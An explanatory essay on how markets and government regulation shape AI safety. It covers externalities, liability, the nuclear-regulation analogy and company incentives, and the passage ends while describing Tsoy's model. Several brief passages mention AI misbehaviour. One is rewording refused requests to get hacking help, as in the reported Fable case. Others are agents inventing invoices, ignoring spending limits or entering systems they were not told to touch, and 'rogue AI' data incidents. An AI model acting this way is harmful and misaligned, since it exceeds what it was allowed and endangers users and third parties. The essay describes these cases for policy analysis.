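# How market incentives and government regulation interact in AI safety policy

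## What do markets and governments each contribute to AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, so most practical safety work happens inside businesses that also need to sell something. Their engineers test the models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and advise on when a model is ready for release. Governments do little of this work, but unlike companies, they can hold every competitor to the same requirement and force a company to pay the people it has harmed. AI safety policy is largely about when to use those powers on companies that know more about the technology than any regulator does.

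### Who builds frontier models, and who else has a stake

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. "General" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data rather than programming each ability separately. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples, and developers then refine the result with further training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and that researchers often cannot trace why it gives a particular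 answer.

Few universities can pay for work on that scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 95 notable models from 2025, a broader category than frontier models. It attributes 87 of them to industry, one to academia and the rest to collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. *Frontier developers* are companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they publish only some of this information. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models.

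The money comes from firms, many of which have more than one interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Those two firms and Microsoft also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and offer models that compete with it. Chipmakers have overlapping interests too. Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Stanford HAI, bought Anthropic shares alongside the public sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's commitments to buy and lease, nearly all of them for computing,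 at about $895 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. At that pace, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so the companies owed that money need Anthropic to keep selling.

AI companies' customers include businesses (nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic) and hundreds of millions of individual users. AI also affects people and organisations that never chose to deal with an AI company, such as a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake sexual image, or a hospital whose network an intruder attacks with a model's help. Governments are responsible for public safety, but they also buy AI for their own agencies and armed forces and want their own country's industry to lead. These aims can conflict. In February 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military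 use of its models.

### Three kinds of harm

How much a company's own interest protects people depends on who gets hurt.

Markets can encourage AI safety when unsafe products harm customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a client bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The agency then has a reason to pay for a safer model, either by training it further on the agency's own data or by paying the developer to do so, and the developer can earn money from the improvement. This requires no government intervention, but it works only to the extent that customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones and take their business elsewhere. Tsoy's model covers only smaller errors of this kind and leaves out catastrophic risks.

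Harm to third parties is different because the injured person is not a customer and can't switch to a competitor. The stranger who made the fake image may be satisfied with the product. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. For example, a factory may save money by dumping waste in a river, which kills fish and dirties the water for people downstream. Externalities can also be good. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that inventors rarely capture the full value of their inventions, since others copy them and build on them. A market can therefore produce too much harm from AI and too little useful research at the same time, and a rule aimed at the harm can make the shortage of research worse.

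The last case is a catastrophe so large that it would also destroy the company. The owners would lose their entire investment, and the staff would suffer along with everyone else, so both have a reason to be careful, and the staff's reason doesn't depend on the share price. But a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a disaster does $30 trillion of damage and wipes out a developer worth $1.5 trillion, which is roughly what Anthropic was worth at its offer price. The owners would bear a twentieth of the loss, and a decision made purely for their benefit would ignore the other $28.5 trillion. There would also be no company left to sue. Insurance may not close the gap either. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported Anthropic's warning to investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

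Markets usually correct carelessness by letting careless firms fail and careful ones replace them, which works only if society survives the failure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are generally optimistic that companies will have adequate reasons to prevent accidents, but they acknowledge that a company could become so big and powerful that its eventual failure might cause civilisation to collapse.

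### The tools of policy

Bryan and Teodoridis list three basic options for a regulator who wants to prevent harm from a new technology: restrict it before release, pull it from the market afterwards, or make the company pay for the damage. They argue that each can, in principle, align a company's incentives with what is good for society. Which one does so in practice depends on how much the regulator knows about the risks and when it learns of them.

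An *ex ante rule* is a requirement that applies before harm occurs. For example, learners must pass a driving test before driving alone, even if they would never have hit anyone. For AI, an ex ante rule might require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, disclose the results or obtain approval before release. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked owes money to a customer who slips and is hurt, which gives shopkeepers a reason to put up warning signs. To write a good ex ante rule, the regulator has to know in advance which precautions matter. Under liability, the company can choose its own precautions, but it will pay for harm only if someone can trace the harm to it and it has the money.

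Companies can also make *voluntary commitments*, which are promises that no law requires. A supermarket that pledges to sell only free-range eggs, for example, may keep its word for years or drop the pledge when eggs get expensive. The main voluntary commitments in AI are *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published plans for testing their models for severe risks and responding to what they find. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Other commitments are simply statements. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

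Government tools typically fail through *regulatory capture*, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. For example, a city taxi board that takes its advice from existing taxi owners might refuse new licences in the name of passenger safety, which keeps fares high without making passengers safer. Even without bribery, capture can happen because the industry employs most of the people who understand the subject, as frontier AI companies do.

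### How rules and profits shape each other

Companies pursuing profit and the governments that regulate them each change what the other does.

Government rules change what is profitable for AI companies. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its most advanced models. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), the trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found that rephrasing a question could get a newly released model, Fable, to reveal information about software vulnerabilities. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to a similar order. If so, the order against Anthropic gave OpenAI a stronger financial reason to be cautious.

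Profits affect which rules pass. A company with large revenues can pay for lobbyists and political campaigns. It also employs people, pays taxes and gives its home country an advantage over rival countries, so officials have their own reasons not to hurt it. Companies sometimes push for regulation, because a careful company may want a law that makes its careless competitors spend as much on safety as it does.

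Suppose a developer has a new model ready to sell, but its testers find that the model sometimes helps users break into computer networks when they reword a request it has refused. The testers ask for six more weeks. The developer faces considerable pressure not to wait, partly because it must pay for computing power either way. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company told investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors without similar constraints.

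Now put some invented numbers on it. Six weeks' delay costs the company $500 million, mostly because customers go to a rival. The extra testing lowers the chance of a serious incident by two percentage points. An incident would cost the company $5 billion in lost business and do $40 billion of damage to other people. For the company, then, the testing is worth 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, and it launches. Counting everyone's losses, the testing is worth 2% of $45 billion, or $900 million, and the company should have waited. (The sum leaves out what users lose by getting a better model six weeks late. And in real life nobody would know the two percentage points with any confidence.)

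Liability changes the developer's decision by making it pay for the $40 billion in damage. If it expects to pay for all of it, testing is worth $900 million to the company, more than the $500 million cost of waiting, so it delays release. An ex ante rule lowers the cost of waiting instead. If every developer has to do the same six weeks of testing, customers can't switch to a faster rival, and that cost might drop from $500 million to $80 million. This is less than the $100 million the company stands to gain from testing even without liability, so it has little reason to resent the rule.

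Each launch decision also helps shape the political conditions under which the company decides about its next model. If there is no rule and the company launches, most likely nothing terrible happens. When legislators next propose mandatory testing, the company can point to a clean record and has more money to argue its case. If an incident does happen, careful companies suffer along with careless ones. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). If the rule exists but a foreign competitor escapes it, customers start leaving again and the cost of waiting climbs back towards $500 million. With up to $420 million at stake in each launch, the company has a reason to press for repeal, or for a treaty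 that covers the competitor too.

### Four broad answers

People who disagree about AI policy mostly disagree about where to intervene in the interaction between markets and regulation. Some would leave safety to markets, arguing that unreliable AI does not sell and that companies learn faster than legislators. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They expect market forces to produce much of the safety and want regulation to cover what markets miss.

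Others would have a legislature or regulator set a *safety floor*, a minimum level of safety legally required of every developer, and penalise those that fall short.

A different group wants to use markets as tools of regulation. Government would make developers pay for the harm they cause, an aim that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes as "internalizing negative externalities". Insurers and private auditors would then have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately and press for precautions.

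The remaining option is for a government, or several acting together, to own or direct the most advanced AI projects, so that nobody's return on investment would depend on how soon a model went on sale.

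## Why do companies build frontier AI when governments built the bomb?

Nuclear energy is the best-known case of a government owning a dangerous new technology outright. From 1942 until 1954, the United States government paid for nearly all American nuclear work, owned the results and decided who could take part. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both suggested nuclear-style oversight for AI, so the comparison often comes up in policy debates. But companies were developing AI before governments began to regulate it, so an AI regulator starts without most of the control that the nuclear authorities had.

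### The bomb as a state monopoly

The science behind the bomb was public at first. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in late 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split in two, and within weeks physicists were discussing the result at a conference in Washington. For the next three years American scientists studied it in university laboratories on small federal grants. Then the Army took over, and in December 1942 President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories for what became known as the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999) reports that the Army had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and that the project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, a workforce comparable to that of the American car industry.

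Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a slightly lower total, $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, and divides it by site. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, cost $1.19 billion. Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million. More than four-fifths of the money went to the two sites that made *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in a chain reaction. Even a country that had the design could not build a bomb without this material, so a government could control who made bombs by controlling the material.

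The atomic bomb was an expensive experiment, but its cost was small for a country at war. The United States spent about three times as much on tanks, according to Brookings.

Companies did much of the work of building the bomb, but the government was the only customer, carried the whole financial risk and decided what to build. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in command, persuaded the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works by appealing to its patriotism. DuPont's managers were reluctant and told Groves that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, so it refused a profit and accepted a fee of one dollar. It agreed to the same fee after the war for a hydrogen bomb plant. According to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, the government paid all the costs, including the salaries of DuPont's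 staff, and DuPont handed over every patent and discovery.

Groves was in as much of a hurry as any company. Manufacturers normally test a new process in a small pilot plant, but Groves skipped that stage because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. German scientists, it turned out, were hardly closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start.

After the war, Congress argued for months about who should take over the project. Many of its scientists opposed the first bill because they thought it would keep research under military control and because it threatened ten years in prison for security breaches. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the Army's factories and laboratories to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) run by five full-time civilians. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the result a "virtual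 Government monopoly", and James Newman, who helped draft the Act, called atomic energy an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy. Companies could not use atomic energy commercially, and the government owned the fissile material and the plants that made it. Information about designing or making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a scientist with no government job, unless the government released it.

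### Opening nuclear power to companies

Congress ended the monopoly eight years later. Some electricity companies had asked for access to the technology, but officials were motivated most by the fear of losing prestige to other countries. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift towards it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and see previously secret technical data, and it made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies.

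The companies were cautious. Nuclear electricity was sure to cost more than electricity from coal or oil, nobody knew which type of reactor would work best, and a bad accident could ruin the owner. A business symposium in 1957 concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick profits for another decade. To bring companies in, the AEC offered subsidies, research in its own laboratories and seven years' free use of the fuel, and Congress added government-backed accident insurance. Some members of Congress were so impatient that they proposed having the government build six pilot power plants itself, but they narrowly lost the vote.

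The AEC now had to promote the industry and regulate it, while still making weapons. Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all of this properly. AEC officials took safety seriously, partly because they knew an accident could set the industry back by years, but they also feared scaring investors away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 the great hazard was that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

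A 1956 case shows how the two jobs conflicted. A group of electricity companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported privately that it did not have enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the AEC had decided, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he was going to the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three to one, on condition that the companies settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. One of the three, Harold Vance, said waiting for the answers might "delay a very important program". When the governor of Michigan asked to see the experts' report, the AEC refused.

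Angry members of Congress considered splitting the AEC in two. Their staff advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to find qualified people for an agency that did nothing but regulate. Congress settled for making the experts' reports public and requiring hearings on every reactor. It put these reforms in the same bill as the accident insurance, and the AEC wanted the insurance badly enough to accept them.

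The arrangement lasted until the 1970s. By then critics were attacking the AEC over radiation limits, reactor safety and the siting of plants, and many supporters of nuclear power also wanted a separate regulator. President Ford signed the law breaking up the agency on 11 October 1974. Safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The NRC (2014) says the separation made oversight of the industry credible. It has an interest in saying so, but the Lake Erie case supports the claim.

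Governments that want their AI industries to be safe and to lead the world have the same two aims as the Atomic Energy Commission, which both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Giving these aims to separate offices makes a conflict between them harder to hide, but someone still has to decide which aim takes priority.

### What brought companies into AI

In the 1940s nobody outside a government had any use for an atomic bomb, and in the 1950s few people would have paid extra for nuclear electricity. Civilians started using AI almost at once. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, reached 100 million users less than two months after its release in November 2022, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Revenue came quickly too. Anthropic had sales of nearly $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, while DuPont's fee for its work on the bomb was one dollar.

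Civilian demand probably explains more than any other difference. The 1946 Act banned companies from nuclear energy, but even after Congress lifted the ban, the government had to subsidize them to enter because there was so little money to be made. AI companies needed no such incentive once they saw that people would pay for their products.

The equipment for AI is also easier to reuse. Within weeks of Japan's surrender, Groves had closed one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and put part of another, which had cost $478 million, on standby. No private buyer had any use for them. An AI developer needs data centres full of specialised chips, and the same chips that train a model can afterwards run it for customers, train the next one or earn rent from another company. If a model disappoints, the developer still has something valuable, which makes it easier to raise the money in the first place.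 (The chips do lose value as better ones appear.)

AI developers got much of their knowledge for free. They took huge quantities of text from the public internet, though some of its owners have since demanded payment, and they built on each other's published research. In 2017 Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that now compete with Google's. Under a rule like the one in the 1946 Act, that paper might have stayed secret. Companies have since become less open. By Stanford HAI's count, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it in 2020. By 2025, only 4 of 95 came with it.

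People who can do this work are scarce, and companies pay them better than universities or governments do. Just Security reports that about 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, compared with around 70% by the early 2020s. The number of AI researchers on university faculties has hardly grown since 2006, while the number of industry positions has grown eightfold. Groves also needed scarce people, but few companies competed with him for nuclear physicists, because industry had no nuclear products to sell.

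Developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and the data centres cost far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four had spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this goes to AI, because Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Even so, the four companies' plans for 2026 come to more than fifteen times the cost of the bomb up to August 1945. Brookings puts that cost at $20 billion in 1996 prices, which is somewhat over $40 billion today.

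Governments have spent far less. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone, according to Just Security. A rich country could spend more if it wanted to, as the United States did for the bomb in 1942. DuPont's managers doubted that the plutonium works would succeed in time, and no private investor would have paid for them, so the government had to. With AI, investors were willing to pay, and governments could get the technology without taking the risk.

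This quickly changed who builds the models. As late as 2014, universities released most significant machine-learning models. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two, as Klyman and Piliero note in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024). In 2025, companies built over 90% of notable models.

### How private is AI, really?

Taxpayers paid for a good deal of what AI companies use, so the contrast with the bomb is only partial. The US Defense Department began funding AI research in the 1960s and also paid for the network that grew into the internet. Many of the people whom companies later hired had trained at public universities or on research grants. But the government kept less control over the results than it did in the Manhattan Project. DuPont had to hand over its patents, whereas since 1980 American law has generally allowed universities and companies to own what they invent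 with federal research money.

Governments are also customers, and in China they are investors. Chinese state funds, including some owned by city governments, have bought stakes in AI companies such as Zhipu. A government that owns part of a developer can influence it without passing a law, but it also stands to lose money if the developer slows down. China's mix of private management and state capital fits neither the government project that built the bomb nor purely private AI development.

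Civil nuclear power may be a better match for AI than the bomb is. Private companies own the plants and sell to the public, an accident would hurt people who never bought anything from them, and the government wants the industry to grow but also has to keep it safe. In the early years, reactor designs were changing too fast for general standards, so the Atomic Energy Commission's staff judged each application separately. The head of its expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". A regulator of frontier models would often be in the same position, because developers are poor at predicting what a new model will do.

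The AEC required one permit to build a reactor and a later licence to load fuel and start it. A comparable system for AI would require permission to train a large model and then permission to release it. But a reactor isn't dangerous until it has fuel, whereas a model can do harm before its release, for example if someone steals it or it gets out of the company's control during testing.

Electricity companies also faced much less competition, since most American ones had a local monopoly in the 1950s. A utility that spent another year on safety tests would lose money, but it would not lose customers to a faster rival. It therefore avoided much of the pressure on the developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose $500 million by waiting six weeks. Nuclear regulators worried that companies would not build at all, whereas an AI regulator is more likely to worry that they will build too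 fast.

### The argument about the nuclear analogy

Critics of the analogy mostly have in mind the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, especially inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to bombs. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three reasons a similar system would not work for AI.

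One difference between AI and nuclear technology is that AI has many more uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is still the bomb. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons. Klyman and Piliero add that inspectors of a nuclear plant know what to look for. A country can generate electricity without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so either activity is a warning sign. AI has no such line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist design a nerve agent.

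Horowitz and Kahn also argue that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. They add that even one old, crude atomic bomb changes a country's standing in the world, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how good it is. Keeping the best chips from a rival therefore only delays the rival. They grant that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might one day give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven.

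These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA. They are weaker reasons for light regulation, and Horowitz and Kahn do not really use them to argue for it. They prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and few AI companies face a requirement that strict.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defends a more modest use of the comparison. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some draw lessons from failure. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs in stages as the controls took effect, but the Soviet Union insisted on a ban first, and the plan soon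 failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that seems designed to preserve another's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord, also covered in the review, looked at how much Soviet spies learned from the Manhattan Project. He argues that if a secret army laboratory leaked that badly, AI developers should not postpone safety research in the expectation of a long lead.

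A weakness in this defence is that if both the similarities and the differences teach something, the analogy can never fail, and almost any piece of history would pass the same test. Hatz shows that nuclear history is worth studying, but whether nuclear rules would work for AI is a separate question that has to be answered for each rule.

The rules for nuclear power stations seem to do better on that test than the treaties on weapons. Hatz finds that researchers who study domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic. They recommend, for instance, requiring developers to show that their risks are below a limit set in advance, so that the regulator doesn't have to prove danger. They also want companies to report accidents and near misses, as nuclear operators do. Neither idea depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons or materials, and accident reporting would be useful even if frontier models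 turned out to be much safer than people fear.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how far governments can rely on chips. Klyman and Piliero think the two technologies are more different than alike, but they still regard chips as a real point of control because few organisations have enough of them to train a leading model. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also accepts the nuclear comparison for the scale of the possible harm, but warns that AI spreads far faster and more cheaply.

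### What a regulator of AI has to do without

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the nuclear fuel it regulated. Even after 1954, a company that wanted to run a reactor had to lease its fuel from the government. An AI developer, by contrast, owns its models and buys or rents its chips from other companies. A government that wants a say in how the developer uses them has to pass a law, interpret an existing one to cover that use, or negotiate as a customer.

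Governments have some control over AI through the supply of chips, because it depends on so few companies. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, as Stanford HAI notes, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. But this control is weaker than the control that fissile material gave. Each bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a government that cuts off the supply prevents further bombs. Training a model takes an enormous number of chips, but anyone who has the finished file can copy it for almost nothing. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model is released, chip controls can limit how many copies people run but cannot recall it. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, because they give off no radiation. And for every government except Taiwan's,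 the most important factory is on foreign territory.

At first, the AEC also knew what its industry knew, because it had its own laboratories and experimental reactors and private companies learned the technology from the government. It did not always share that knowledge with the public, or even with the governor of Michigan. AI companies develop the knowledge themselves, and some of the leading ones no longer reveal how large their models are, how much data they used or how long training took. A regulator has to ask the developer for these facts and then find staff who can tell whether the answers are complete. Congress worried about finding nuclear regulators in the 1950s, even though the government was then the main employer of nuclear experts. An AI regulator has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

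Perhaps the largest difference is how easily the government can stop the work. Groves could order a uranium plant closed because the government owned it and nobody outside the government relied on its product. A government that wanted to halt frontier AI would need legal authority and would probably have to defend its decision in court. Businesses that relied on the models would complain, and developers in other countries would continue unless their own governments stopped them too. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its most advanced models, but Anthropic still had the models and the people who had made them, and its competitors were still in business.

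## What reasons do companies have of their own to make AI safe?

A government that does not own AI models has to rely partly on what the companies that own them would do anyway. These companies already spend money on safety that no law requires, and some of that spending pays for itself by improving the product. How much a company will spend for this reason depends on who notices when a model fails and who bears the losses.

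*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argued that AI companies have the same incentives to make safe products as companies in other industries, but that these incentives look weaker in AI. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. There is surprisingly little later evidence, but it fits both claims.

### Why safe AI should sell

Askell and colleagues start from a standard result in the economics of product safety. If buyers know how dangerous a product is, they will pay less for a risky one or refuse to buy it, so the company that makes it loses money even without regulation. The company may also lose its reputation, face lawsuits or provoke strict regulation of its whole industry. These losses matter most to a company that expects to deal with the same customers for many years.

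The argument is stronger for AI because much of what people call safety is the product working as intended. Suppose an accounting firm lets an *AI agent*, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions, pay its suppliers. The agent invents an invoice, ignores a spending limit, or logs into a system that nobody told it to touch. The firm will stop using the agent, whether engineers call this a safety failure or a bug. Anthropic has warned investors that its models might act against a user's intentions in this way, for instance by getting into other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The harm an uncontrolled agent can do also grows with the job. A chatbot that misreads a question wastes a minute, but an agent with access to the payroll can do damage that takes weeks to undo, so a developer that wants to sell agents for valuable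 work needs to be able to control them.

Some engineering work also improves both safety and product quality. Developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an effective way to make a model both helpful and harmless. A developer that skipped it to save money would have a less helpful and more dangerous chatbot.

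Anthropic makes much the same case to its customers. Dario Amodei attributes the company's commercial success to its safety work, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Ghose, who heads Anthropic in India, told an audience in Bengaluru that for customers "trust trumps everything else" (Business Standard's *Responsibility, trust critical for AI systems*). These are sales pitches, but a company that builds its brand on safety does have more to lose from an accident than one that doesn't, and Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and its results (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

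Companies also risk losing customers after a scandal. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed technology chiefs at very large companies, and TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now* reports that 81% of them were testing or using at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. A business that already works with three developers can drop one without much disruption, which makes its threat to leave more believable.

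Finally, companies consist of people, and most people would rather not hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues treat AI companies as pure profit-seekers in most of their analysis, but they call this a worst case and do not find it plausible. They also worry that people who expect companies to care only about money may help make that true.

### What customers have rewarded so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It relied instead on economic theory and studies of other industries, which gave cause for concern. More evidence has appeared since, mostly news reports about what business customers ask for.

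Companies that buy AI models ask for performance first. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, the intended use was the biggest factor in which model a company chose. Technology chiefs preferred OpenAI for general chat and customer support, and Anthropic was gaining ground because its models were better at writing software and analysing data. Some mentioned greater trust, a fairly ordinary kind of safety, as an advantage of models that reason at length before answering.

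Companies that buy AI also have a reason to demand safety, at least for themselves, because they want control over their own data and systems. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion piece in Singapore's *The Business Times*, argues that more testing by the developer does not by itself make a chief executive willing to connect an agent to payroll or customer records. The executive also wants to know what the company is accepting by giving the agent access.

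Incidents seem to affect what companies buy. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that a string of "rogue AI" incidents made businesses more afraid that a model would collect or publish their data without permission. Many were looking for ways to depend less on the leading developers, for example by running open-weight models on their own equipment. The market argument implies this kind of reaction. Unfortunately, it moves work to models that are harder to safeguard, since nobody outside the business can monitor how it uses them. The move may protect the business's secrets without making other people safer.

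A dispute over stored data shows the difference between these two kinds of safety. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. It promised not to train on the data. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* explains that an attacker can split an attack into requests that each look innocent, so a developer needs records to see the pattern across them.

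Customers objected strongly to the rule. Within a day Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the policy, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, which cited The Verge. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that the industry "totally rejected it". Anthropic exempted the latest version of another model, Opus, but Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the policy remained unpopular. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's earlier warning that the rule would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and in August OpenAI advertised that eligible business customers could use its best models without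 having any data stored.

In November Anthropic began to release a replacement, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Customers still have to keep the records for 30 days, but they do so on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records periodically and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack, but Anthropic cannot read the conversation that triggered the alert. OpenAI has been testing a similar system, in which automated checks identify the type of misuse without showing its staff the text.

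This can be seen as a success for the market, since competition pushed two companies to look for ways of catching attackers without reading their customers' secrets, and the monitoring survived. But customers pushed only for more privacy. Outsiders, such as hospitals that intruders might attack, gained the most from the original rule, while customers lost some privacy. Hospitals couldn't credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere if Anthropic kept too few records of other people's chats.

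There is even less evidence that accidents cost developers revenue. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% over the third quarter of 2026, which is slow only compared with its own earlier growth. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to strong competition from OpenAI, models that users disliked and the dispute over stored data. If he is right, Anthropic lost some sales because of a safety measure but none because of a safety failure. This is one commentator's interpretation, though, and nobody outside the company can separate the causes.

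The best-documented threats to Anthropic's revenue came from the government. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company told investors it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the February dispute over military use, in which the president also ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic added that measures like the forced withdrawal in June could harm its reputation with customers. The February dispute arose because Anthropic was seen as too cautious, while in June officials acted before customers had much chance to react to the reported weakness in Fable's safeguards.

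None of this proves that customers would forgive a serious accident. Companies rarely say publicly why they left a supplier, and if a scandal cost a developer 5% of its sales, the loss would be hard to spot in its accounts while it was growing by 45% a quarter. The record does show that buyers will act quickly to protect themselves.

### Who pays for safety: Tsoy's model

Business customers have reason to want safer models, and developers have reason to sell them. Tsoy has worked out mathematically how much safety these incentives produce for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad advice.

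In the model, one company, the provider, sells access to an AI model to several client firms that compete with one another. The AI lowers each client's production costs but sometimes causes accidents, which cost the client money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider loses nothing directly when an accident happens. Everyone wants only profit, and they act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
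2. Each client bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

The provider can foresee the later steps when it makes its choice. So can the clients when they make theirs.

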